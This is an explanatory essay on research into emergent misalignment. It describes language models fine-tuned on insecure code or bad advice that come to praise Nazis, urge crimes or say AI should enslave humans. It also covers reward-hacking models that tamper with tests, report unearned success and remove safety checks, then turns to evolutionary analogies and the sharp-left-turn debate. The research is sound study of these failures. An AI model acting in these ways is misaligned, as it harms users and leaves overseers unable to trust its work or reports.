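The journal paper *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, training the finished model a little further on 6,000 requests for programming help. Each request was paired with an answer that consisted only of code with a security hole, without comment or warning. Afterwards the model produced insecure code more than 80% of the time, as intended. But when the team asked it eight open questions, such as what it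 would do as ruler of the world, 20% of its answers were misaligned. They included claims that AI should enslave humans, praise for Nazi ideology and recommendations to commit crimes. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to these questions. The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models. Betley and colleagues call the effect *emergent misalignment*.

The researchers also trained models on three comparison sets: secure code, examples of complying with harmful requests, and the same insecure code given to users who had asked for it, for instance for teaching. None of these produced similar behaviour, so the security holes alone were not enough to cause it. The behaviour seems to have come from training on examples in which the assistant betrayed a user who wanted working code. The insecure-code model still refused openly harmful requests, so it had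 not simply lost its safety training.

### The answers that made no sense

A GPT-4o judge gave each answer two scores from 0 to 100, one for harm and one for coherence, and the team excluded the incoherent answers. The 20% is therefore a share of the coherent answers only. Suppose a model gives 100 answers, of which 40 are incoherent, 12 are harmful and 48 are fine. Its misalignment rate is 12 out of 60, or 20%, even though it gives more incoherent answers than harmful ones.

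Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, scored both qualities in four models, with 240 answers to the same eight questions from each version:

| Model | Coherence: original | After secure code | After insecure code | Alignment: original | After secure code | After insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.5 | 98.4 | 95.8 | 93.2 | 95.7 | 67.7 |
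| GPT-4.1 | 99.2 | 95.5 | 80.1 | 93.3 | 93.6 | 41.9 |
| Qwen3-235B | 98.8 | 45.6 | 51.2 | 93.1 | 82.1 | 61.0 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 96.7 | 76.7 | 42.5 | 88.8 | 83.5 | 53.5 |

GPT-4o was almost purely redirected. It lost a quarter of its alignment score and almost none of its coherence. Qwen3 lost about half its coherence whether it was trained on secure or insecure code, so the loss came from training only on code rather than from the security holes. The holes did lower its alignment. In GPT-4.1 and Qwen3.5, the holes seem to have reduced coherence as well. The judge could give an alignment score to only 140 of the 240 answers from the Qwen3.5 model trained on insecure code. Part of the difference between the two families may come from the training method, because the GPT models were trained through OpenAI's service and the Qwen models were not.

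The widest survey so far is *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026), which trained eight open models on each of 13 flawed datasets, including insecure code, wrong mathematics and bad financial advice. It measures eight kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception and discrimination, on questions outside the subject of the training. If *r* is the share of misaligned answers before training and *r′* the share afterwards, the shift is

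Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r)

so a model that goes from 20% to 60% has a shift of 0.4/0.8, or 0.5. The averages over all the datasets were:

| Model | Misalignment shift | Change in share of coherent answers (points) | Change in ability tests (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | −23.0 | −6.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | −11.1 | −1.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | −26.5 | +1.0 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | −14.2 | +1.3 |
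| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | −16.7 | −5.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | −12.9 | +0.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | −0.9 | +0.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | −0.1 | +0.2 |

Models trained on correct answers to the same questions hardly shifted, so the flaws caused the misalignment. Domingues and colleagues regard lost coherence as a side effect of fine-tuning that does not consistently track misalignment. In their data, the correlation between lost coherence and misalignment is about 0.7 across the eight models, but about 0.4 without the last two, which barely changed in any respect. The training method did not adjust the part that combines information from different words in 48 of Qwen3.8-27B's 64 layers, which may explain why that model hardly changed.

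After training, Qwen3-8B did slightly better on the ability tests, which covered science questions, school arithmetic and following instructions, although a further quarter of its open answers had stopped making sense. Costa and Vicente likewise found no detectable loss on a test of knowledge in 57 subjects, and every fine-tuned model always gave a valid answer letter. The models had kept their knowledge but lost some of their ability to hold an ordinary conversation. Short exam questions don't reveal that loss because they leave little room to ramble or start writing code.

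To produce misalignment without the incoherence, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless tips on extreme sports instead of code. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports that a model with 14 billion parameters then gave misaligned answers 40% of the time while staying 99% coherent. Flawed data can therefore redirect a model with almost no loss of coherence. This doesn't always happen, though. Most of the datasets in the 2026 survey contained no code, and coherence still fell.

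### A change of character

The leading explanation for why training on insecure code can lead a model to praise Nazis is that it changes which character the model writes as. A language model first learns from text by and about every sort of person, real and fictional, and can continue text in any of their voices. Later training makes it answer as a helpful assistant. A malicious or careless character would write insecure code without a warning. Training on such code raises its probability, most easily by making the whole character more likely, along with its other habits.

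A reader who updates beliefs about an unknown programmer would behave similarly. Suppose the odds are 1 to 1,000 that the programmer is malicious, and that malicious programmers leave a security hole in half of their programs while honest ones leave one in 5%. Each insecure program multiplies the odds by 10, so after three such programs the odds are even. If the customer asked for the hole, both kinds of programmer would supply it and the odds would not change, which fits the harmless result of that comparison set. Real training is more gradual.

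Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found evidence for the explanation inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits a model's internal activity into millions of features, and looked for features that became more active after training on bad advice. The most influential one responds to quotations from morally questionable characters, so they named it the "toxic persona". Adding it to the original GPT-4o's activity made that model misaligned, and subtracting it from misaligned models' activity suppressed their misbehaviour. The phrase "bad boy persona" also appeared in the written reasoning of some models that they rewarded for bad answers.

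Two papers from 2026 extend this to open models. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues raised the misalignment rate of well-behaved models to as high as 62% by turning up single features. They searched a million web documents for text that activates these features and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues used a model's activity before the bad training to predict how well aligned its answer to a given question would be afterwards.

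The most direct test is to block the characters during training. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) removed a small set of directions from a model's activity throughout fine-tuning, and misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero. Removing the same number of random directions left the rate at 27.5%. Blocking the characters also raised coherence from 85.9 to 96.3, so some of that model's incoherence seems to have come from the change of character itself.

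Costa and Vicente conclude that training on insecure code damages a model's ability to keep characters apart, perhaps in addition to selecting a worse one. They had models play 100 characters, such as a Himalayan tour guide, and rate moral statements from 0 to 5. The original GPT-4o chose 0 or 5 for 19% of its ratings, compared with 48% after training on secure code and 73% after insecure code. Answers also varied more when the same character rated the same statement again. Although the insecure-code models were misaligned, most of them rated care and fairness highly when answering as themselves, whereas a model playing a villain rates both low. Secure code did some of the same damage, so the damage is partly an effect of narrow training in general. This capability failure is confined to a single skill, and GPT-4o still looked up numbers in a table without a mistake in 300 attempts.

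### Bad data that only lowers quality

Most of the datasets behind these results contain deliberately wrong answers written by a language model. Developers are more likely to be careless with data full of ordinary human mistakes. Wang and colleagues also trained GPT-4o on data of this kind, using vulnerable code from public projects and people's wrong answers to maths problems.

Misaligned answers appeared only alongside incoherent ones. Among versions of the model that stayed below a low limit on incoherence, fewer than 1% of answers were misaligned. The bad human data was only slightly worse than good human data, and neither activated the toxic persona much. One model trained on harmless Python code advised a user with a trespassing neighbour to urinate on the user's own lawn "to assert dominance", which is more muddled than malicious. Misalignment and incoherence both fell when GPT-4o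 lightly reworded the human examples before training, which suggests that the unfamiliar style caused much of the harm. Human error in training data looks more likely to make a model worse than to redirect it, although the team does not rule out that nastier human data could redirect it.

Even training on the original insecure code often fails to redirect a model. In the eight models studied by Domingues and colleagues, it produced, on average, no misaligned answers to the original eight questions, though it increased discrimination on their longer test. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) found a consistent effect in only 2 of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters, but training on bad medical advice misaligned all 12.

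The strongest effect in that study was in DeepSeek-V3.1. Given the opening "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would", the version trained on secure code wrote "end the friendship", while the one trained on insecure code described tracking the person down with a gun. Costa and Vicente trained the same model on the same kind of code but got something close to capability failure instead of redirection. The model answered most questions with code, and they could score only 18 of 240 answers, so they left it out of their results. Their training used many more steps, each smaller, and their test asked questions instead of giving sentences to complete.

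### From gaming tests to deceiving users

Flawed examples can also come from the model itself. If a faulty grader rewards cheating, the model learns from its own successful cheats. Wang and colleagues compared two copies of a model from OpenAI's o3-mini family, one with a strict grader and one whose grader missed tampering with the tests. The copy with the faulty grader learned to cheat about 80% of the time. The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 synthetic answers containing cheats.

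Neither cheating model gave a misaligned answer to the main set of questions, but both did worse than honest versions in subtler situations. They more often gave confident answers that would have required tools they did not have, and more often removed safety checks to gain speed when a task rewarded it. GPT-4o's toxic persona also became more active, though less than after training on bad advice. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), at Anthropic, used the kind of reinforcement learning that the company uses for its products, and also found that learning to cheat on coding tasks led to misalignment well beyond those tasks.

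These models kept their programming skill, and their new misbehaviour resembled what they had learned to do, which was to report success without earning it. This is easier to call redirection than a model suddenly expressing enthusiasm for Nazis.

### Most answers stay normal

Even strongly affected models mostly behave well. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) tested models trained on bad medical, financial and sports advice on 168 unrelated prompts, and between 27% and 35% of the answers were misaligned. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training on risky financial advice raised the rate of misaligned answers in Llama-3.3-70B from zero to about 41%. By contrast, the GPT-2 model trained with the flipped reward wrote explicit text regardless of the prompt.

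The choice of questions inflates some of the misalignment rates. Schreiber and Goldstein point out that the first team picked its eight questions because they showed interesting behaviour, and that the rate was 20% on those questions but 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, rescored one set of answers with different judges and cut-offs and got rates from 3.7% to 12.9%. They also trained a small Llama model on harmless but odd material, such as unpopular tastes in art, and about 5% of its coherent answers counted as misaligned. A rate of a few per cent is therefore weak evidence that a flaw has redirected a model's capability toward wrong goals.

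A low rate can still matter to users. If each answer independently has a 6% chance of being harmful, a user who receives ten answers has a 46% chance of getting at least one harmful answer.

But the objection is reasonable as a point about goals. Betley and colleagues describe the behaviour as diffuse and not directed at any goal, which is why they distinguish it from goal misgeneralization. The same model recommends a bank robbery in one answer and gives sound advice in the next, and its bad answers have only their tone in common. The model keeps its skills, as redirection requires, but its behaviour doesn't consistently bring about one outcome. I would call this a partial redirection of the model's character, and I wouldn't expect such a model to work around an obstacle the way a reward-hacking agent does.

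### Undoing the damage

The misalignment is easy to reverse, at least in GPT-4o. Wang and colleagues found that 35 small training steps on secure code reduced the share of misaligned answers to 0.1%, and the same number of steps on good health advice reduced it to 0.5%. That little retraining could hardly have rebuilt a lost ability, so the model's helpful character must have survived the bad data largely intact.

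Researchers disagree about whether developers can avoid the problem by stopping training early. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of each model during training on insecure code. In five of the seven runs that ended in misalignment, they found a copy that had learned at least 90% of the task and was not yet detectably misaligned. DeepSeek-V3.1 reached that point after 8 of 40 steps. Betley and colleagues followed a smaller Qwen model and concluded that stopping early would not be a simple solution, because the model was still improving at the task after it became misaligned. When Schreiber and Goldstein trained models on bad medical advice, they could not separate learning the task from becoming misaligned either. Stopping early seems to work when the flawed task is very different from the behaviour developers want to protect.

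Cleaning the data can prevent visible harm even if some bad examples remain. Wang and colleagues trained models on mixtures of good and bad examples, and misalignment appeared once 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. With 5% bad data, the toxic persona feature was already more active, though the model still passed every test question.

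## Mutations, misled instincts and human desires

People on both sides of the argument about AI also appeal to biology. They often fail to distinguish copying errors in genes, sound instincts that misfire when the environment changes, and human desires that no longer lead to many children. Evolution has no designer or intended goal, so we need another standard for what counts as an error. An organism's *fitness*, roughly the number of surviving offspring it leaves, works well enough for mutations and instincts, but much of the argument about humans is about which standard to use.

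### What most mutations do

A mutation is biology's closest equivalent to a typing error in a program. Virologists can measure its effect by comparing how fast a mutant virus and the original multiply. A relative fitness of 1 means the mutation makes no difference, and 0 means it is lethal.

For *The Mutational Robustness of Influenza A Virus*, Visher, Whitefield and colleagues (2016) made 128 influenza viruses with one mutation each. They called a mutation lethal only after three failed attempts to grow the virus, and 31.6% of the mutations were lethal. Whether a mutation is lethal depends largely on whether it alters a protein, and many mutations don't. *Mutational load causes stochastic evolutionary outcomes in acute RNA viral infection* cites an influenza experiment in which about 35% of the mutations that changed a protein were lethal, and none of the others were.

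The table adds five more organisms. The dengue figures come from *Principles of dengue virus evolvability derived from genotype-fitness maps*. The figures for two other viruses, which infect animals and plants, come from *The Fitness Effects of Random Mutations in Single-Stranded DNA and RNA Bacteriophages*. The figures for wild yeast, from *Estimating the Fitness Effects of New Mutations in the Wild Yeast*, and for wild mice, from *Contributions of Protein-Coding and Regulatory Change to Adaptive Molecular Evolution*, cover only mutations that change a protein.

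| Organism | Worst effects | Other mutations |
|---|---|---|
| Dengue virus | 8–12% lethal | 25–28% harmful, 0.5–1.5% beneficial, the rest with no clear effect |
| Vesicular stomatitis virus | 40% lethal | 13% lower fitness on average |
| Tobacco etch virus | 41% lethal | 13% lower fitness on average |
| Wild yeast | 32% strongly harmful | About 20% effectively neutral, the rest mildly harmful |
| Wild mice | 77% strongly harmful | Few nearly neutral |

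The yeast and mouse figures are not comparable with the others because the researchers inferred the mutations' effects from how common different variants are in wild populations, rather than by making mutants. In these studies, "strongly harmful" means only that natural selection reliably removes the mutation, as measured by N·s, where N is the effective population size and s is the fraction of fitness lost. The threshold was 100 in the yeast study and 10 in the mouse study. In a population with an effective size of a million, an N·s of 100 corresponds to a fitness loss of 0.01%, which is too small to notice by watching the organisms.

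The virus experiments are better evidence of what random errors do. The effects of dengue mutations cluster around lethal and neutral, and few are beneficial. A random change to a working virus therefore tends to kill it, do nothing or make it slightly worse.

That supports the expectation that errors break things, but less than it seems to. Fitness is a single score, so a mutation that made an animal build a perfect organ in the wrong place would register only as harmful in these studies. Viruses also have few capabilities that an error could redirect.

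### Legs in place of antennae

Some mutations in fruit flies produce a well-formed organ in the wrong place. The gene *Antennapedia* normally helps determine what the middle part of the fly's body becomes. *Homeotic Genes* describes a mutant in which a piece of chromosome has flipped, putting the gene under the control of another gene's promoter, a stretch of DNA that switches genes on. *Antennapedia* then becomes active in the head, and the fly grows a pair of legs where its antennae should be.

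The gene acts as a switch and does not contain the plan for a leg. In the head, its protein shuts down another gene, *homothorax*, which normally keeps an antenna from developing as a leg. *Recurrent NFIA K125E substitution represents a loss‐of‐function allele* reports that another switch, the human gene *NFIA*, also turned antennae into legs when researchers activated it in developing flies. *Drosophila relics hobo and hobo-MITEs transposons as raw material* describes a mutant of a related fly species that has legs in place of antennae. About 6% of the mutant flies also had eyes on those legs.

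This seems to be redirection, because the leg-building process still works and consistently produces one outcome. An experiment in *Transcription factor TFIIEβ interacts with two exposed positions in helix 2* also shows that a misplaced switch does more damage when it is more functional. When the researchers made fly embryos produce the normal *Antennapedia* protein in the wrong places, one body segment took on the identity of its neighbour in every embryo. When they altered the protein at two positions, the segment was normal in about 80% of embryos. Damaging the misplaced protein therefore protected most of the embryos, much as a less accurate grader would have protected GPT-2 after the sign flip.

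By those tests, the mutation redirects the fly's development. But the adult fly has lost its main smell organs and gained two legs that can't reach the ground, so the animal as a whole has mostly lost capability. The same experiment shows both outcomes in one embryo, because the normal protein also stopped the head from folding into place. Flies with two copies of the original mutation die as embryos, presumably because they have no intact copy of the gene to do its normal job.

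Competence survives these mutations because development is modular. One gene turns on a large set of others, and an error in where it is active leaves those other genes intact. A mutation inside one of the genes that build leg muscle would more likely produce a bad leg. Few mutations hit a gene that controls a large set of others. *In situ mutational screening and CRISPR interference define apterous cis-regulatory inputs* puts the number of fly genes that encode proteins of the same family as *Antennapedia* at 103, out of roughly 14,000, and many of those 103 do not control the identity of a body part.

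### Sound instincts in a changed environment

An animal can also go wrong without any error in its genes. In 1983 the entomologists Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz described male jewel beetles in Western Australia trying to mate with discarded beer bottles. The bottles were brown and shiny like the females, with rows of small bumps near the base that reflected light much as a female's wing cases do. When Gwynne and Rentz laid four bottles on open ground, beetles flew to two of them within half an hour. A wine bottle of a different brown attracted none. The males persisted even when it was dangerous, and one kept trying to mate while ants bit it.

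The rule the males followed had worked well before there were bottles. Suppose that a mating is worth 100 units of fitness to a male and that a wasted approach costs 1. If p is the chance that an object is a female, an approach pays when

100p > 1 · (1 − p)

that is, when p is above 1/101, or about 1%. A male that inspected every candidate carefully would avoid a few wasted trips but lose some matings to faster rivals. Selection therefore favours a loose rule, and how loose depends on what other brown, shiny objects are around. Bottles change the calculation. They are common, they never fly away, and they are larger than any female, so they can attract males more strongly than the real thing. The cost of an approach is then no longer 1, since a male may stay for hours.

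Artificial light near a beach can cause either kind of failure in sea turtle hatchlings. Hatchlings usually leave the nest at night and crawl toward the brightest part of the low horizon, which on a dark beach is the sea. On a beach with street lamps or hotels, some crawl steadily inland toward the lights, which biologists call misorientation. Others wander in circles, which biologists call disorientation. This distinction closely matches the one between redirection and capability failure. Both behaviours can kill the hatchling, through exhaustion, predators or traffic.

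Ecologists call such cases evolutionary traps. An animal relies on a cue that used to indicate a good choice, but a rapid change in the environment makes the cue lead to a bad one. In some traps, the thing that gives off the cue gets worse. For example, a meadow may still look like a safe nesting site even though a farmer now mows it early. In others, something worthless gives off the same cue, often more strongly. The trap is most severe when animals prefer the bad option to a good one that is still available.

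The cue plays the same role as the end wall did for the CoinRun agent. This suggests that an animal in new surroundings can act skilfully on the wrong object only if something there clearly triggers its rule. If the cue disappears, or comes from several directions at once, the animal is more likely to wander or do nothing. Brown and Young's maze agents seem to have behaved similarly.

Nobody knows how often a change of environment destroys a capability and how often it redirects it toward a wrong goal, partly because a beetle trying to mate with a beer bottle is much easier to notice than one that fails to find a mate.

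These instincts are also rigid. A beetle does not look for better bottles or make them. The trap persists because nothing in the animal's behaviour corrects the error, not because the animal defends it. There is also no clear answer to whether a hatchling has the wrong goal (brightness) or a false belief (that the hotel is the sea), because both would lead to the same behaviour, just as a thermostat with a bad sensor behaves like one with a wrong setting.

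### The argument from human evolution

People, by contrast, know that contraception prevents pregnancy, and reminding them of this would not make them stop using it. They also make their own traps, such as ice cream and video games. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore treat humans as the best available precedent for a capable AI with the wrong goals.

The argument starts from *inclusive genetic fitness*, which counts the copies of an individual's genes that spread through its own offspring and through relatives it helps. For millions of years, selection favored traits that raised this fitness. But it could not produce a brain that pursued fitness directly, because no ancestral brain could represent such an abstract idea. In *Thou Art Godshatter*, Yudkowsky points out that people have had the concept of natural selection for less than two centuries. Selection instead produced brains with many separate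 motives, such as hunger, lust, curiosity and love of children, which usually led to surviving offspring in ancestral conditions.

Humans then became intelligent enough to understand fitness, but they kept their old motives and used their new abilities to satisfy them more fully. Soares adds that you would resist if someone offered to replace your enjoyment of food with calculations about your genes. On this account, training can select very strongly for one thing and still produce a highly capable mind that wants other things. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*, Yudkowsky and Soares use this comparison in their 2025 book to argue against the intuition that selecting for friendly responses will produce a friendly AI.

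Soares's *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* (2022) distinguishes two claims. The modest one is that people regularly trade fitness off against other things they value. This is hard to dispute, since few men compete to donate sperm, although it would be an easy way to have many children. The stronger claim is that if an AI cared about goodness only as much as humans care about fitness, the future would not be particularly good. Most of the replies concern the difference between these two claims.

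### Did evolution have a target to miss?

Kaj Sotala, a writer on AI and psychology, objects that evolution selects for particular traits rather than for fitness itself, and that the traits it favours change with the environment. In English cities black with soot, birds easily spotted pale peppered moths, so dark moths became common. When the air got cleaner, pale moths returned. Selection acted on the moths' colour, and fitness measures how strongly it favoured one colour over another. *Concepts of fitness and selection* (2013) supports the technical point, arguing that fitness can be understood as a measure of the intensity of selection under each of four major definitions.

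Selection does not even reliably raise a population's average fitness. Suppose some bushes evolve trunks and shade their neighbours. The taller plants get more light and spread, but once every plant has a trunk, each puts energy into wood that could have gone into fruit, and they all leave fewer offspring than the bushes did.

If evolution's targets were particular traits, humans seem to have strayed much less from them. Selection favoured people who wanted sex, wanted children and cared for them, and most people still do. It also favoured weighing children against other needs. Foragers limited family size long before modern contraception, sometimes by infanticide, because a mother on the move could not carry several small children. Sotala concludes that human desires have carried over into modern life fairly well, and that an AI trained consistently toward one target might do even better.

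The changing targets for the moths' colour had reproduction in common: dark moths spread because they survived and reproduced better, and pale ones returned for the same reason. The argument also requires only that people's old drives have new consequences, as a taste for sugar does in a supermarket, not that people have acquired new drives. Sotala accepts that much, but disputes the further claim that human history shows an AI's behaviour will depart drastically from what its makers trained.

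I think Sotala has the stronger argument here. We can't tell from one species how large such a departure usually is, and its size depends on whether we compare people's behaviour with "have as many descendants as possible" or with "want children, among other things". But if Sotala's description is right, nothing much went wrong, so humans are not an example of competence surviving an error either.

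### Eight billion people

*Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (Cannell, 2023) accepts reproduction as the standard and argues that humans meet it. There are about 8 billion people and at most a few hundred thousand chimpanzees. If intelligence tended to make species lose interest in reproducing, we might expect to find ruins left by earlier intelligent species, but there are none. Cannell regards contraception as a minor issue because many other mechanisms keep the species going when one fails in some individuals.

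A critic replied that selection does not favour large populations. It favours genes that become more common relative to their rivals, and the two can diverge. Take a gene that gives its carriers 1% more surviving offspring than non-carriers but lowers everyone's offspring by up to 10% as it spreads. If x is the share of carriers and each parent would otherwise leave one surviving offspring, the numbers are

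carriers: 1.01 × (1 − 0.1x)
non-carriers: 1 × (1 − 0.1x)

Carriers stay 1% ahead whatever x is, so the gene spreads to everyone. Each parent then leaves about 0.91 offspring, and the population shrinks by 9% a generation. The critic's standard is whether people spread their own genes as well as they could, and they plainly don't. Cannell answers that in many species most individuals leave no offspring, so individual failures are normal and only the species' result matters.

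In a later dialogue, *Are humans misaligned with evolution?*, the critic argues that the large human population is a by-product of farming and medicine, which people developed for their own reasons and which happened to increase their numbers for a time. The critic says we should judge what people want by what they do when they are rich enough to choose, and many then choose small families. The critic eventually doubts that evolution has a goal, because it does not plan.

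Grace offers a broader standard in *Have we really forsaken natural selection?* (2024). In the widest sense, selection favours whatever continues to exist, and humanity may last a very long time and spread to other stars. Commenters objected that survival is useful for almost any goal, so a species that survives need not share anyone's particular aims. That objection seems right to me, and it also weakens Cannell's case. A misaligned AI would also try to survive and multiply, and its success wouldn't reassure anyone, because its makers want something else from it.

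Cannell's comparison also works only for large populations. If a single AI system came to control the future, no others could compensate for its errors. Cannell compares this to a medieval person suddenly taking over the world by magic, and estimates a 50% to 90% chance that the result would still score well on fitness, which leaves a high risk of disaster.

### Learning within a lifetime

Other critics accept that humans pursue the wrong things by evolution's standard but deny that AI training resembles evolution. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, points out that evolution adjusts genomes, which specify how a brain learns and what it finds rewarding. The brain then learns on its own, and most of what it has learned is lost when the animal dies.

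At two updates a second, a brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation, while evolution makes one. Once culture let people pass on even one part in 10,000 of what they learned, human knowledge could grow about 100,000 times faster than the genome could change. Pope argues that this explains humanity's sudden rise and that AI developers have no similar pool of lost learning to recover. *We don’t understand what happened with culture enough* disputes this history because other animals also pass on what they learn, as songbirds do with their songs, so culture alone may not explain humanity's rise.

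Pope's more important point for the question of wrong goals is that ancestral and modern humans come from two separate training runs, with the same reward but different surroundings. Nobody was trained in the ancestral environment and then released into the modern one. A child born today does all its learning in the modern world, and it likes ice cream because it has eaten ice cream and found it rewarding.

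If Pope is right, contraception and ice cream are poor examples of goal misgeneralization and look more like reward hacking. The genome rewards sweetness, which accompanies nourishment in some environments but not in others, and people learn to get that reward efficiently. This is still redirection, since the learner remains highly capable, but the fault is in the reward rather than in the goals the learner formed from it.

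Byrnes (2025), in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, agrees that learning within a lifetime is the closer comparison but draws a more worrying conclusion. Byrnes replaces evolution with Ev, an imaginary designer who built humans 100,000 years ago and wanted them to have many descendants. Ev gave them a learning algorithm and sensible rewards, such as pain for injury and pleasure for sweet food, and tested them in Africa, where they did well. Then she left them alone, and today she comes back.

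She finds people taking drugs to suppress the hunger she gave them, using hormones to prevent pregnancy and exploring imaginary landscapes on a screen. Other animals have also surprised her, usually because the climate changed or a new species arrived, but humans changed their surroundings themselves and then responded to the new options. Byrnes notes that many of these inventions satisfy the original rewards more directly than anything in the test environment did, although people often refuse such shortcuts, as most do with cocaine.

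The story also avoids Sotala's objection, because Ev, unlike evolution, is a designer with an intention. It supports the claim that she would be surprised, but leaves open whether she would be pleased. Byrnes says that one could give her different aims that would all have led to the same design, and that modern life would disappoint her under some of them but not others.

Pope's answer, as summarised in *My objections to “We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*, is that developers can penalise bad behaviour when they see it, whereas evolution could not penalise a desire for ice cream before ice cream existed. Byrnes accepts that developers have tools evolution lacked, including tests in closed environments, ways of inspecting a model's internal activity and supervision while it works. But an AI that invents new technology will have options that its developers did not think of and so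 could not include in its training. Much therefore depends on how long a system acts and learns unsupervised, as with the slogan "reality hits back".

Pope goes further, arguing that once we understand why humans turned out as they did, and see that those causes are absent from AI development, we can learn nothing about AI from evolution. In *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz objects that this standard would rule out most arguments from precedent, since the details always differ. Pope replies that a superficial resemblance between two processes is not evidence if their causes are distinct. Both points are fair. The single example of humans is enough to prove that a learner can remain capable while pursuing something other than the objective that shaped it, but it is poor evidence of how likely this is under a different training process.

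### Breeders instead of nature

Since the 2025 book, critics have proposed animal breeding as a closer precedent than natural selection. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* argues that breeders, like people who train a model for a task, choose which behaviour to reward. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) also objects to the comparison with natural selection, because training adjusts a network's individual weights, while natural selection can act on a brain only indirectly, through the genome. Their opponents reply that finer control over today's models does not remove the main danger, which is that developers may get only one chance with the first system powerful enough to take over.

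Breeding gives people more control, and dogs are on the whole much friendlier to humans than wolves are. But breeders make errors too, and these can either destroy capability or redirect it toward the wrong goals. Bulldogs bred for flat faces often struggle to breathe. Border collies, bred to gather sheep, sometimes herd children, joggers or cars with the same crouch, stare and circling run that they use on a flock.

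## Whether current AI models err consistently or at random

*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) examines whether AI models fail by systematically pursuing goals nobody intended or by being a "hot mess", whose actions serve no goal. The first kind of failure would produce the same mistake each time, as when a border collie keeps rounding up joggers, while the second would produce different mistakes. The paper compares a hot mess to an industrial accident, in which an AI means to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry until the plant melts down.

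### Bias, variance and error-incoherence

If a model attempts the same question many times, its average error splits into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Squared bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance measures how widely its answers scatter around that average. Error-incoherence is variance divided by error, so it is 0 if the model makes exactly the same mistake every time.

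If a question has four options and A is right, A can be written as (1, 0, 0, 0), B as (0, 1, 0, 0) and so on. The error is the sum of the squared differences between the model's answer and the right one, which is 0 for a right answer and 2 for any wrong answer. A model that always picks B has a squared bias of 2 and no variance. A model that guesses evenly has an average answer of (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼), so its squared bias is (¾)² + 3 × (¼)² = 0.75. Its variance is also 0.75, so its error-incoherence, the share of its error that comes from variance, is 0.5.

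| Answers over many attempts | Squared bias | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always B | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Even guessing | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| A 40% of the time, otherwise B | 0.72 | 0.48 | 0.4 |
| A 90% of the time, otherwise B | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.9 |
| A 90% of the time, otherwise B, C or D equally | 0.013 | 0.187 | 0.93 |

Pure guessing scores below 1 because a guesser's average answer is also wrong. On a single question like this, only a model nearly always right can score close to 1. The last two rows have almost the same score, although one model always makes the same mistake and the other makes three different ones. A high score therefore mostly means that the model sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails, not that its failures differ.

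### What the experiments found

The researchers tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 models, all current in mid-2025.

| Test | Task | Attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA | Graduate-level science questions | 30 per question |
| MMLU | 5,700 questions in 57 subjects | 30 per question |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 programming problems, checked by unit tests | 30 per problem |
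| Model-written evaluations | Questions about safety, such as whether the model would accept being disconnected | 30 per question |

On the science questions, the leading models gave a probability for each option instead of a single choice. The main results split the error using KL divergence, but squared error gave the same trends.

The most robust finding is that error-incoherence rises with the length of a model's reasoning or the number of actions it takes. Longer reasoning usually means a harder question, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question, splitting them at the median reasoning length. On GPQA, the two halves were about equally accurate, but the longer attempts had much higher error-incoherence. On SWE-bench, attempts with more actions showed the same pattern.

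For programming, the calculation uses only whether each unit test passed. Suppose an agent passes a test in 18 of 30 runs. Its error is 0.4, made up of a squared bias of 0.16 and a variance of 0.24. Its error-incoherence is the variance divided by the error, which is 0.6, the same as its pass rate. The score would be identical whether the agent made the same mistake in all 12 failed runs or a different one in each. The result shows that agents become unreliable on long tasks, but not that they fail in a different way each time.

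Model size had a less consistent effect. The researchers grouped the MMLU questions by how long one Qwen3 model reasoned about them. Larger Qwen3 models had lower error-incoherence on the easy groups but higher on the hardest one. As model size increased, bias fell at a similar rate on all the groups, but variance fell more slowly on hard questions.

A model can improve greatly and still score as more incoherent. For example, a hypothetical small model with a squared bias of 0.4 and a variance of 0.4 has an error-incoherence of 0.5. A larger model with a squared bias of 0.1 and a variance of 0.2 has less than half the total error, but its error-incoherence is 0.67.

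The critique *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* points out that Google's Gemma 3 models became less incoherent with size on four of the five question groups and only slightly more incoherent on the hardest. The critic thinks the upward slopes for Qwen3 are noise. Meta's Llama 3 models showed no such rise on hard MMLU questions. Hägele and colleagues now describe the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence as inconsistent, which seems fair. In their Qwen3 data, reasoning length predicted error-incoherence much better than model size did.

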